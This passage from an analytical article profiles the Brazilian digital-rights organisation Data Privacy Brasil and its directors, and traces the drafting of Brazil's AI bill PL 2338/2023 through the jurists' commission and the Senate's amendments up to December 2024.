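# Data Privacy Brasil, Bruno Bioni, Rafael Zanatta and Brazil's AI bill

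## The organisation and its leaders

Data Privacy Brasil is a Brazilian organisation that teaches, researches and campaigns on data protection and digital rights. It opened in 2018 as a school for privacy professionals in São Paulo and soon added a non-profit research association. Since 2022 it has also worked on a general Brazilian law on artificial intelligence. The bill, PL 2338/2023, was introduced in the Senate in May 2023 and passed there in December 2024. It then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in May 2025. The bill would classify AI systems by the harm their use could do, give rights to the people they affect, and make the national data protection authority, the ANPD, the coordinating regulator.

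Bruno Bioni, Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli, all trained as lawyers, ran Data Privacy Brasil together from 2023 to 2026. Bioni also sat on the commission of jurists that wrote the first draft of Brazil's AI bill.

### A school, an association and a slow merger

The school developed alongside Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD. When Congress passed the law in 2018, companies and public bodies had too few people who understood it. In its report on 2022 and 2023, Data Privacy Brasil (2024) traces its beginnings to 2017, though elsewhere it says the school was founded in 2018. For the first two years, the school mostly trained professionals. Its 58-hour course on the theory and practice of data protection has had 1,500 students.

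The research association came next, with grants from the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Access Now. Some of the organisation's documents date it to late 2019 and others to 2020. According to Datasphere Initiative's *Data Privacy Brasil*, the founders started the association in 2019 and formalised it in 2020. The school is a separate limited company, Data Privacy Ensino Ltda. *Rafael Zanatta*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), names Zanatta, Bioni and Renato Leite Monteiro as founders of the association. On its website, Data Privacy Brasil calls Bioni a co-founder of the organisation, without distinguishing the school from the association.

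Early on, the association studied the use of personal data in the pandemic and in criminal prosecutions, and whether companies that accumulate data also gain market power. It took part in a Supreme Court case about the national statistics office, IBGE, in which the court recognised data protection as a separate fundamental right. It then spoke at Senate hearings on the amendment that added this right to the constitution. The association therefore had some experience with the court and the Senate before senators turned to AI.

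Data Privacy Brasil's school and association seem to have begun acting as one organisation in 2023 and finished merging in 2026, though its own accounts differ. *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), its set of proposals on the AI bill, describes them as a single body from 2023. Its report on that year instead describes two "sister organisations" that were still integrating and had a common strategy running to 2026. The current website dates their integration to 2026.

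Data Privacy Brasil is a small organisation. A policy paper of June 2026 lists 27 people: three directors, five coordinators and a team of 19 that includes researchers, designers, a podcast producer and interns. Its research covers three areas (governance and regulation, asymmetries of power, and platforms and digital markets). It also runs an annual international conference and says it has trained more than 6,000 professionals.

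### Who pays, and the interest in regulation

The Data Privacy Brasil association publicly reports a budget of R$2.79 million in 2022 and R$3.76 million in 2023. International non-governmental organisations supplied 83.9% of the two-year total, or about R$5.5 million. Brazilian ones supplied 9.5%, and companies supplied 6.6%, down from 21% in the previous period. The main funders in 2023 were the Ford Foundation, Luminate, the New Venture Fund, the National Endowment for Democracy, the Brazilian Instituto Clima e Sociedade and Google. The association's statutes cap company donations at 30% of revenue, and independent reviewers examine any donation above R$200,000.

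Google's presence on that list is awkward for a group that lobbies on AI law, but corporate funding totalled R$433,900 over two years, and the association depends far more on foreign philanthropy. The report also lists employees of Twitter and the digital bank Nubank among the members of the association's advisory council in those years.

The published budget appears to cover only the association, not the school. The organisation lists courses, certifications and consultancy among its activities, but the three shares above add up to 100% without income from any of them.

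Selling compliance training and advice gives the organisation an interest in regulation. The LGPD created the market for its courses, and an AI law that obliges companies to assess and document risks would create another. For example, Data Privacy Brasil's *Proposta Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (June 2026) includes a draft article under which the federal government would foster training for data professionals in the public and private sectors. Later in the paper, the organisation cites its own course for staff of the Procons, Brazil's local consumer protection agencies, as evidence that such training is needed. The course had 76 students, with Procons from every state represented.

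The organisation is open about what it sells. The two safeguards it describes on its website are a financing policy, which covers donations, and a conflict-of-interest policy, which covers employees whose outside projects might clash with the association's interests. But as described there, neither deals with paying students or consultancy clients who would gain or lose from a law the organisation is promoting. The organisation has also trained staff at the ANPD, the proposed AI regulator, which may have paid for the training.

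A commercial interest of this kind gives the organisation a reason to favour a law with many procedural requirements. It is a much weaker explanation for why the organisation would press for rights that individuals can enforce, or for limits on the police, since these bring a training school little business.

### Bioni, Zanatta and Rielli

Bioni holds a master's degree in civil law and a doctorate in commercial law from the University of São Paulo, and did research at the European Data Protection Board, the Council of Europe and the University of Ottawa. He teaches at two private institutions, ESPM and IDP. Besides the jurists' commission, he has served on a Superior Electoral Court advisory committee on internet platforms and co-chaired a task force of the T20, the network of research institutes that advises the G20. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bruno Bioni* lists much the same posts.

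He also sits on the National Data Protection Council (CNPD), a consultative body with members from government, business, academia and civil society. CNPD (2025) lists him among its civil-society members. In a text on his reappointment for 2024 to 2026, Data Privacy Brasil (2024) names some thirty organisations, including groups from Nigeria, Kenya and Paraguay.

The first of Bioni's two main books examines the function and limits of consent, the oldest device in privacy law, by which people agree to the use of their data. The second is about accountability, the principle that whoever uses the data must answer for it and be able to show that they handled it properly. This shifts the burden from the individual to whoever uses the data. Bioni applied the argument to AI early. In a 2019 chapter with Maria Luciano, he asked whether data protection laws might bring the precautionary principle,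 familiar from environmental law, into AI regulation. The organisation's 2026 policy paper cites that chapter and treats precaution as continuous and open management of risk, with the participation of those affected. On this reading, uncertainty is a reason for closer scrutiny before data is used, but seldom for an outright ban.

He also sees a role for incentives. The same paper draws on his essay about Brazil's plan for the "internet of things" (networked everyday devices), in which he argues that privacy can become a competitive advantage if the state rewards it, much as environmental law grants benefits to cleaner technology.

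Zanatta came to data privacy through consumer law. He studied law in Maringá, took master's degrees in São Paulo and Turin, and wrote his doctorate at the University of São Paulo, with a period at the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam. The European Data Protection Supervisor's profile, *Rafael Zanatta*, matches this account. Before the association existed, he led the digital rights programme at Idec, a consumer defence institute, and brought some of Brazil's first privacy class actions.

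His 2023 book on the collective protection of personal data draws on that experience. When a company misuses personal data, each person may lose very little and have little reason to sue, but the harm across millions of people, or to one disadvantaged group, can be large. Collective protection lets a consumer body, a prosecutor or a public defender act for all of them. He also edited a volume on data, digital markets and competition, which the Senate's digital library published in open access in 2022.

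Rielli, who has a law degree from São Paulo and a master's in philosophy from Tilburg, worked on freedom of expression at Artigo 19 before joining the organisation in March 2019. She led its data protection observatory and later its institutional development. In July 2023 she became the third director, alongside Zanatta as president and Bioni as vice-president.

Rielli stepped down as co-director in July 2026, and Zanatta is now the only executive director. Bioni chairs the Members' Council, where Rielli also has a seat. The three were directors together during nearly all the events in the later sections.

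### The law they started from

The LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018, governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data, defined in IAPP's *Brazilian General Data Protection Law (LGPD, English translation)* as information about "an identified or identifiable natural person". Anyone who uses such data needs a legal ground, such as consent or a company's "legitimate interest". People can ask what data an organisation holds on them, have it corrected or deleted, move it to a competitor, withdraw consent and object to unlawful uses. They can also ask for a review of decisions that a machine alone has made about them. Congress wanted a human to carry out that review, but the president vetoed the requirement in 2019 and the veto stood, so the question was still open when senators took up AI.

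The ANPD writes the detailed rules under the LGPD and enforces them. Miola (2025) records in *Voto nº 49/2025/DIR-IM/CD* that a provisional measure of 17 September 2025 turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency, and that a new statute protecting children online added to its agenda that year. Law 15.352 followed on 25 February 2026, and the ANPD approved a plan to align its rules and internal structure with the law (ANPD, 2026).

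Public bodies' compliance with the LGPD is uneven. The organisation's 2026 policy paper cites a federal audit of 387 public entities, in which almost 60% had barely begun to adapt to the law and 72% did not prepare impact reports on the risks of their data use. In 2023, only 36% of town halls had a person or department in charge of data protection.

Data Privacy Brasil's approach to AI reuses most of its ideas from data protection and consumer law. An algorithmic impact assessment closely resembles the data protection impact report, and the duty to document a system's risks extends Bioni's idea of accountability to AI. The approach also adopts consumer law's premise that the two sides are unequal. A person refused credit by an algorithm knows far less about the decision than the bank does, so the law should lean towards the person. But if most public bodies audited had scarcely begun to apply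 the LGPD years after it passed, an AI law built on similar paperwork could also go largely unapplied.

### How the organisation works on a law

The organisation used this method most elaborately in its work on a national data protection policy. The CNPD began preparing guidelines for such a policy in late 2024, and the organisation published its own proposal in June 2026 after six months' work. Its researchers compared 39 existing national policies, reviewed the literature, interviewed Marcelo Sodré, a scholar of Brazil's consumer protection system, and drew on meetings with civil society groups before drafting articles. One article would create a national system joining the ANPD, the justice ministry's digital rights secretariat and the CNPD. Another would require a public report every two years, and a third would place police and intelligence uses of data under the ANPD's supervision.

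Each proposal pairs an argument with wording that an official could copy, and the organisation used the same format for its September 2025 proposals on the AI bill. Bioni sits on the council that advises on the policy, while his organisation petitions from outside.

The timing of a proposal to change a bill in Congress matters as much as its wording, and the 1988 Constitution sets the order in which a bill proceeds. A senator's bill starts in the Senate, and a deputy's starts in the Chamber. That house sends it to its standing committees or, if it touches many subjects, to a single special committee. One committee member, the rapporteur, writes the report on the bill. Rapporteurs hear witnesses, accept or refuse amendments, and may replace the whole text with their own, so lobbyists on all sides write to them first. The committee votes on the report, and a major bill then goes to the full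 house, where an ordinary law needs a simple majority with more than half the members present. A motion of urgency can bring the bill to the floor before the committees finish.

The second house then reviews the text. If it approves the bill unchanged, the bill goes to the president; if it rejects the bill, Congress shelves it. If it amends the bill, the text returns to the house where it began, which can accept or refuse the changes but cannot write new ones. The president has 15 working days to sign the bill or veto all or part of it, and if the president does neither, the bill is approved. Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority of both deputies and senators. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so senators decide whether to accept any changes the deputies make.

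The bill on digital markets, PL 4675/2025, would create a unit for large platforms inside CADE, the competition authority. Coutinho (2026), in *Data Privacy Brasil maior integração do PL de Mercados Digitais*, reported that the organisation wrote to the rapporteur, the deputy Aliel Machado, on 29 June 2026, when the bill already had urgent status and was awaiting a floor vote. The organisation praised the structure of Machado's text and asked for limited changes: closer ties to the LGPD, more transparency from the regulator and more public participation.

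Machado's final report was out by 9 July. MLex's *Brazil’s digital markets bill advances in Congress with modifications* (2026) highlights two changes from the first version. Machado cut the time a platform stays under the special rules from ten years to six, and allowed reviews of CADE's decisions after two years. Neither change concerns data protection, so they are no evidence that the letter influenced the text.

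## The jurists' commission of 2022 and the bill it drafted

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it. Two of them, PL 5051/2019 by Senator Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, did little more than list principles. The third, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, was more detailed, and the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it. On 3 February the Senate began to consider all three together (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*). Two weeks later Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created a commission of jurists to draft a single text to replace them.

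PL 21/2020 attracted the most criticism, much of it for having too little substance. Some of this criticism came from Data Privacy Brasil. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes spoke for the organisation on a panel about risk on 29 April 2022, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). According to the summary of the hearings in Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), her main point was that none of the three bills had a procedure for assessing risk. The bills also lacked any mechanism to coordinate the regulators of different sectors.

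PL 21/2020 made fault the main basis for civil liability, so a person harmed by an AI system would usually have to prove that someone had been careless. Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, criticized this approach at the hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He argued that Brazilian law already drops the fault requirement for unusually risky activities and most consumer cases, and that one rule for every use of AI made no more sense than one rule for every use of medicine. In a later University of Brasília dissertation, Oliveira Neto scored five AI instruments, ranked the jurists' text highest, and judged that PL 21/2020 relied too heavily on self-regulation.

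### Eighteen jurists and 900 pages

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for most questions of federal law, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The other members were Bioni, Danilo Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Mariana Valente, Ana Frazão, Claudia Lima Marques, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Wederson Siqueira, Juliano Maranhão, Thiago Sombra, Georges Abboud, Frederico D'Almeida, Victor Marcel Pinheiro, Estela Aranha and Filipe Medon. Wimmer represented the ANPD, the national data protection authority, and Doneda and Mota Alves sat on the CNPD, its advisory council.

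The commission had 120 days, which the Senate later doubled, and began with hearings. Over four days in April and May, about 60 guests spoke on 12 panels. They included speakers from Mercado Livre, Meta, the banking federation Febraban, the National Confederation of Industry and several digital rights groups. A two-day international seminar followed in June. The commission also received 102 written submissions, including one from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 civil society and academic organisations. It asked the Senate's advisers to study AI regulation in more than 30 OECD countries.

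Mendes's main lesson from the hearings, she said in May, was that principles can guide judges well but are often less useful to developers, who need concrete duties and procedures. The commission's members then drafted chapters in five subgroups.

The commission approved the report on 1 December 2022, at the meeting transcribed in Senado Federal's *10ª* (2022). Nobody dissented, and Mendes said the members had hardly imagined reaching unanimity. Maranhão pointed out that they had left AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and public investment in the technology, for later. Doneda, who was too ill to attend the vote, died before the commission handed over the report of more than 900 pages on 6 December.

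### Bioni's part

Bioni coordinated one of the five subgroups, and Doneda, Wimmer, Keller and Valente coordinated the others. The subgroups covered concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk categories and impact assessment, incentives for innovation, and supervision. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists the coordinators and the subjects without pairing them, so it does not show which subject Bioni's subgroup covered.

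The one hint is in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 8ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022), the agenda for the seminar's second day, which lists him as chair of a panel on regulatory techniques and the risk-based approach, with speakers from the European Commission, the World Privacy Forum and ITI, a technology trade group. That role would fit the coordinator of the risk subgroup, but chairing a panel is weak evidence of who drafted a chapter.

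The public sessions show little else about any one member's influence, because the members had their substantive arguments in private. Marques said at the last session that they had spoken little in public and done a great deal in their other meetings.

Bioni spoke mostly about method at the opening session, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He stressed that two of the commission's three phases would be for listening. He wanted the commission to learn from the global South as well as from Europe and the United States, and to ask how Brazil could compete in AI as well as how to limit its harms. Frazão, who spoke just before him, said that regulating AI meant managing a series of trade-offs.

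Bioni took up that word in a speech on 6 December, saying the draft had helped to demystify some of those trade-offs. He argued that a law could protect the person whose credit or cash transfer depends on an automated decision and still give companies predictable rules. The justification Pacheco attached to the bill five months later makes much the same points, using the same phrase, "most vulnerable link", and similar examples. Bioni may have written that passage, or he may have been paraphrasing the commission's shared explanatory text, which he mentioned in the speech.

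Besides Gomes, Zanatta took part as a guest, on the panel about supervision on 13 May. Data Privacy Brasil therefore had a member on the commission and accounted for two of the roughly 60 witnesses, a modest share.

### The text of May 2023

Pacheco presented the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. The bill has 45 articles and places duties on suppliers and operators. Suppliers develop an AI system for the market or for their own services, and operators use one for anything beyond personal, non-professional purposes (Article 4). Mendes had described three pillars to the commission: rights for the people affected, risk tiers, and governance duties for suppliers and operators.

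The bill assigns systems to risk tiers using a list of purposes. Before releasing any system, the supplier makes a preliminary assessment of its risk (Article 13). Mendes called this simple, since the supplier only has to check whether the system's purpose appears in the law.

| Tier | Uses | Main duties | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk (Article 14) | Subliminal techniques that lead people into harmful behaviour; exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as age or disability; illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by the state | Total ban | Strict |
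| High risk (Article 17) | Fourteen purposes, including school admission, hiring, credit, essential services, health, courts, policing and border control | General duties, plus documentation, automatic logs, testing, human supervision and an algorithmic impact assessment | Strict |
| Everything else | Any purpose outside the two lists | General duties on transparency, data management and security | Presumed fault |

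Suppliers have an incentive to place their own systems in the lowest tier, so the draft requires them to keep a record of the assessment. The regulator can reclassify a system and punish a false or incomplete assessment. It can also add uses to the lists based on any of nine criteria, such as the number of people affected or the difficulty of reversing the harm (Article 18). Before adding a use, it must hold a public consultation and study the effects of the change.

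Article 15 would let the police use live facial recognition in public spaces only if Congress passed a specific federal law and a court gave permission, and only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to find victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress. Speakers at the hearings had named police facial recognition among the uses that a law might ban outright, so the draft did not go as far as some of them wanted.

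The liability rules in Article 27 follow the same tiers. A supplier or operator under strict liability pays for its share of the harm even if it took every reasonable care, while one under presumed fault can avoid liability by proving it was not to blame. This split resembles a European Parliament proposal that speakers had raised at the hearings. The trade association P&D Brasil had also asked for liability to vary with risk, although it said the European text left low-risk systems under ordinary fault. Consumer cases would stay under the stricter rules of the consumer code (Article 29). Fines could reach 2% of a company group's Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million per infringement (Article 36).

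### Rights that do not depend on the tier

The bill sets out rights before it sets out risk tiers, and the rights do not depend on the tiers. Anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know beforehand that they are dealing with one and what it does (Article 7), and to ask for an explanation of its decision, prediction or recommendation (Article 8).

The bill gives people stronger rights when a decision could affect them more. If a decision has relevant legal effects or significantly affects someone's interests, they can contest it and ask for a human review (Articles 9 and 10). If its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or if it could endanger life or physical safety, a human must take a meaningful part in the process and make the final decision (Article 11). These rights depend on the decision's effect on the person, not on whether the system is classified as high-risk. For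 example, a social network's system for closing accounts is not on the high-risk list, but someone who depended on an account could still demand a human review.

Article 12's ban on discrimination also covers every tier. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of characteristics such as race, gender, class, age or disability, with the aim or effect of restricting their rights. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. Both definitions come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism. Indirect discrimination matters more for AI because a system that is not given a person's race can still learn to use their address as a substitute.

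The tiers draw heavily on European plans. On the commission's first day, Cueva described the EU's plans for regulation by risk and mentioned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability as two of their examples. Article 14 of the draft included both. The rights provisions had no real counterpart in the European Commission's 2021 AI proposal, which placed duties on those who supply or use AI systems. People affected by those systems had to rely mainly on data protection law for a right to human review, and on other laws for compensation. The Brazilian draft put the duties, the right to human review and compensation in one statute, so that people would still have claims even if a supplier's assessment or the law's own classification understated a system's risk.

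### A refused benefit, step by step

Article 17 lists systems that decide who is eligible for public assistance. Suppose a software company develops one and a federal ministry wants to use it for a cash benefit.

If the company finds the purpose on the list during its preliminary assessment, it must then produce an algorithmic impact assessment. The people who write it need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and must be able to work independently (Article 23). They record the foreseeable dangers, how many people the system could harm and how badly, the results of tests for discrimination, and the risk that remains after precautions. Where the harm could be irreversible, they must also consider incomplete or even speculative evidence (Article 24). This applies the precautionary principle, which Bioni had written about in 2019. The regulator receives both assessments and puts the public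 part in an open database (Articles 22 and 43).

Under Article 21, the ministry itself must hold a public consultation and a hearing before using the system, keep a log of who uses it and why, and make sure the data represent the people who will apply. If the impact assessment reveals risks that nobody can remove or substantially reduce, the ministry must stop using the system.

Now suppose the system refuses a woman because an old record shows a job she has since lost. The ministry should already have told her that a machine would take part in the decision. She can ask for an explanation, free of charge and in language she can follow, and the ministry must answer within 15 days, or 30 if the case is complex. The explanation must cover the data used, where they came from, the criteria and, where appropriate, how much weight each one carried. Once she knows about the old record, she can have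 it corrected, contest the refusal and ask the responsible official to review it. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the ministry would have to reconsider her case by another effective means.

The cause might instead be her address. If the system marks down applicants from certain districts, and most people there are black, she could argue indirect discrimination. The ministry would need to show a legitimate reason for the criterion.

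If it does not resolve her complaint by the deadline, she can petition the regulator (Article 32). She can also go to court, alone or through a collective action like those Zanatta used to bring (Article 6). In court, she would have to show that the system harmed her, but not that anyone was negligent.

If the same mistake had come from a system outside the high-risk list, she could still have demanded an explanation, a correction and a human review, but the requirements for an impact assessment and a prior public hearing would not have applied, nor would strict liability. The draft's individual rights and its rules for high-risk systems therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Rights help only people who know about them and have time to complain, and many people applying for a cash benefit do not. The assessments and hearings are supposed to catch mistakes before anyone needs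 to complain, but they depend on a company and a ministry examining their own system honestly.

### Welcome and criticism

In *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Zanatta and Bioni welcomed the bill on behalf of Data Privacy Brasil. They praised its focus on rights, its stricter controls on high-risk uses, its liability rules and its protection against discrimination. They also hoped that Congress would discuss it properly with Brazilian society. Bioni had helped draft the bill as a member of the commission, which the note discloses. He said the proposal "avoids the trap of false trade-offs", such as the idea that regulation would stifle innovation.

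Others made the same claim, including Pacheco in his justification. A representative of P&D Brasil had also told the commission in April 2022 that innovation and fundamental rights were compatible, in the same speech in which he warned against heavy duties on low-risk industrial systems. The claim is general enough for people who disagree about almost every article to accept. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) later defended it with the example of Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which grew up in a heavily regulated sector. Pix shows that regulation and innovation can go together, but the central bank led its development, so it is weak evidence of what an impact assessment would cost a small software company. The commission conceded that there is a cost, since Article 32 of its draft allows the regulator to set different requirements for small businesses and startups.

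Pedro Ramos is a lawyer who advises technology companies and sits on the advisory council of the Brazilian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau. In *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), he called the jurists' bill technically well made and the most complete of the four then in the Senate. But he thought it went too far in replacing vague principles with specific duties, imposing so many that the largest companies, which can best afford to comply, might gain even more power.

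Ramos also objected that a list of high-risk uses written into the law would soon be out of date, that the model was too close to the European one, and that data protection had too much influence on the whole. The commission's membership gives that last complaint some support. Article 18 partly addresses the first objection by allowing new entries, but it doesn't provide for removing obsolete ones, which would probably take another law. Ramos also complained that the industries that use AI had taken little part in the debate. This is hard to reconcile with the presence of banks, online retailers and manufacturers on the panels, but it may be fair for some of the other industries he names, such as energy and construction.

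Ramos's sharpest complaint was that the commission set aside PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had held hearings on and passed, and started from scratch without explaining why in its final report. He accepted that this was a legitimate choice, but suggested that rivalry between legislators or hostility to large technology companies might explain it.

No member of the commission seems to have answered him directly, but the minutes contain part of the explanation. Pacheco had asked for a replacement text, and Mendes had said in May 2022 that the hearings showed a need to go beyond the existing bills. At the December vote she credited the Chamber's bill with recognising international principles and the role of those who develop and use AI, and said the commission had tried to build on it. Palhares and Villela (2023) observed in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado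 Federal* that the report, like PL 21/2020, drew on OECD recommendations. Ramos's own list of what PL 21/2020 lacked, including rules on excessive risk and corporate governance, is close to the commission's reasons for wanting more.

Pacheco filed the text as a new bill, although the commission's task had been to draft a substitute for the existing ones. His reason is unclear from the above, but the choice gave senators the final decision on amendments, whereas a substitute for PL 21/2020 would have gone back to the deputies.

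## The bill in the Senate, 2023 to 2024

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary AI committee to examine Pacheco's bill and competing bills. Its work plan, published by Senado Federal, allowed 120 days, but it took almost sixteen months. Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião* (2024) lists 13 full members, with Carlos Viana as chair and Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut, as vice-chair.

The rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party (PL) whom government senators also trusted. Mota Alves credited Gomes with the constitutional amendment on the right to data protection, about which Data Privacy Brasil had spoken at Senate hearings. Gomes presented a report on 18 June 2024 and revised it on 4 July, 28 November and 3 December. By then senators had proposed 198 amendments.

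### Bioni's testimony

Bioni testified by video on 17 October 2023, alongside four other former members of the jurists' commission: Mendes, Mota Alves, Maranhão and Sombra. Each had about ten minutes. The transcript is Senado Federal's *5ª* (2023).

Bioni spent much of the speech answering people who preferred a short law of principles, such as PL 21/2020. Bioni argued that procedures make principles usable, and that a ban on discrimination would achieve little without a right to an explanation, transparency and impact assessments. Bioni added that UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union all agreed that regulation was necessary and had to spell out rights and duties. This appeal was less convincing, since the OECD and UNESCO texts are non-binding recommendations, and PL 21/2020 had also drawn on the OECD.

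Bioni then defended the combination of risk tiers and rights. The same technology, sometimes trained in the same way, can filter job applications or run a simple website chatbot, and only the first use affects someone's access to work. He therefore argued that a law should regulate how the technology is used. He said it should also let the regulator move uses between tiers after consulting companies, civil society and academics, which would make it harder for any one interest to capture the regulator. He conceded that the draft could define more clearly how the regulator itself would answer for its decisions.

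Bioni favored supervision that combined a central authority with sectoral ones, rather than a choice between them. A coordinating authority would set minimum duties for every field, and the regulators of fields such as health or banking could add to them.

Bioni's most tactical argument was that senators should accept PL 2338/2023 as the starting point for debate. The LGPD had stalled in Congress until most participants accepted one bill in this way, which companies, academics and civil society could then improve. Finally, he compared innovation to a marathon and argued that a loss of public trust would slow the adoption of AI. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence on how much trust the proposed duties would create or what they would cost.

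Gomes replied that critics of the jurists' text had so far offered general warnings and few specific changes. One had objected for five minutes without being able to propose an alternative. Gomes asked the jurists to follow the remaining hearings and respond to any precise objections, which kept Bioni and the others involved after their commission had ended.

### The technical note of 2023

Data Privacy Brasil made the same case at greater length in a study with funding from Luminate, Eko and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. In *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) compared the Brazilian bills with the EU's AI Act, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a Chilean bill, and documents from the OECD, UNESCO and the United States. The comparison covered risk-based regulation, algorithmic impact assessments and generative AI. They wanted to find out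 how far Brazil's proposals were compatible with foreign ones without copying them uncritically.

They found that most proposals define the unacceptable and high-risk uses and leave everything else in a residual category. Good proposals also give criteria for updating the list. Among the Brazilian bills, only PL 2338/2023 did both. The proposals differed mainly in how far they would go. For example, some banned biometric identification in criminal prosecution, while others suspended it until a specific law existed.

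Bioni and colleagues recommended that developers publish at least a version of the results of impact assessments, that affected groups take part, and that the assessments cover social rights as well as individual ones. They used environmental law as the model because Brazilians can already speak at hearings on environmental impact studies and sit on councils with rule-making powers.

Generative AI was harder to fit into a risk-based law, which regulates a system according to its use, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. The researchers still thought that, with suitable adjustments, a law could govern these models.

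The favourable result is unsurprising, because Bioni had helped write the bill that came out best and the study measured it partly against the foreign texts that had inspired it. But the study also criticised the bill for not expressly including collective interests such as work and the environment in impact assessments, and for lacking a chapter committing the state to positive policies and permanent public participation. The study treated the rights that applied at every level of risk as a sign that the bill had reconciled risk regulation with rights. The Senate later removed several of those rights from the lower levels.

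### What the Senate changed

| Subject | Draft of May 2023 | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights at every risk level | Information, explanation, privacy and non-discrimination; contestation and human review of decisions with significant effects | Information, privacy and non-discrimination (Article 5) |
| Extra rights under high risk | No separate list | Explanation, contestation and human review (Article 6) |
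| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Optional (Article 12) |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Compulsory for high-risk systems | Compulsory for high-risk systems, with fewer requirements (Article 25) |
| Liability | Strict for high and excessive risk; presumed fault for the rest | Existing civil and consumer law, with easier proof for some victims |
| Workers | Labour rights as a founding principle; hiring as a high-risk use | Guidelines for public policy added |
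| Information integrity | No specific duties | A founding principle, with few specific duties |

The change to Articles 5 and 6 matters most to individuals. The woman in the earlier example who was denied a cash benefit could still demand an explanation and a human review, because eligibility for public assistance is a high-risk use. If an algorithm closed someone's social media account, that person would lose both rights under the AI bill. They could still request a review under the LGPD, but it doesn't guarantee a human reviewer. Even under Article 6, human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

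Gomes explained many of the changes in the session of 5 December 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He had changed Article 6 and the bill's scope partly to meet amendments from Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. The minutes do not show which of them, if any, proposed limiting explanation and review to high-risk systems.

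Article 12 now provides that a developer or user of AI "may" make a preliminary assessment. Gomes described this as a move from a compulsory procedure to good practice, made out of respect for economic freedom. The duties for high-risk systems still apply to a company that skips the assessment. But the company may not realise that it has those duties, and the regulator would no longer have a routine record of how it classified its system. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) later asked deputies to reword the article.

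Six senators (Pontes, Oliveira, Marcos Rogério, Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus) proposed ten amendments on impact assessments. Gomes, the rapporteur, partly accepted them to remove requirements he called excessive. He refused a further round of amendments because the rules were already much looser. Data Privacy Brasil's main worry was a wider exemption for development and prototyping, which would have let companies avoid basic assessment duties during those stages. Gomes rejected one amendment to widen the exemptions, saying the text already had a broad one for research and development.

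The Senate also dropped the link between risk tiers and liability. Under the text it passed, consumer cases follow the consumer code, and other cases follow the Civil Code and special laws. Judges choose between fault and strict liability based partly on the system's autonomy and risk. They must reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or the system's workings make proof excessively difficult. Victims of high-risk systems can therefore no longer count on strict liability, but they may still win their cases.

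Senators from the left and the right proposed amendments on work. Humberto Costa, of the Workers' Party (PT), wanted a human to review algorithmic decisions about workers, and cited app workers who lose their jobs without learning why. Gomes, the rapporteur, rejected most of these proposals, arguing that the bill should offer minimum guidelines and leave the government to develop the policy. He did add support for training programmes, which Fabiano Contarato had proposed in an amendment.

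The Senate added provisions on information integrity, roughly the accuracy and reliability of information, and later removed most of them. The version of 28 November classed some systems that select and recommend content on internet platforms as high-risk. Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas asked Gomes to take them off the list, and he agreed. He also removed the spread of false information as a reason for adding new high-risk uses, and deleted an article on generative AI and information integrity. Costa argued that information integrity concerned the quality of an AI system's output and had nothing to do with policing what people share. Later in the session, Marcos Rogério objected that somebody would have to decide which information was reliable, and feared a "ministry of truth".

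Marcos Rogério's objection is somewhat persuasive against letting a regulator judge political content, but less so against regulating recommendation systems. A law could require companies to test those systems for harms such as compulsive use by children, without anyone ruling on what is true.

The committee also added protections. It expressly banned systems made to produce or spread child sexual abuse material, and it created duties for general-purpose and generative AI, which Bioni, Garrote and Guedes had found difficult. A new chapter on copyright gave creators rights over works used to train AI. Pro-Música Brasil (2024) had asked for such protection on 8 April, in a joint letter from music, film, publishing, theatre and press organisations. By December, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres were among the artists who supported Gomes's text.

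### The case from industry

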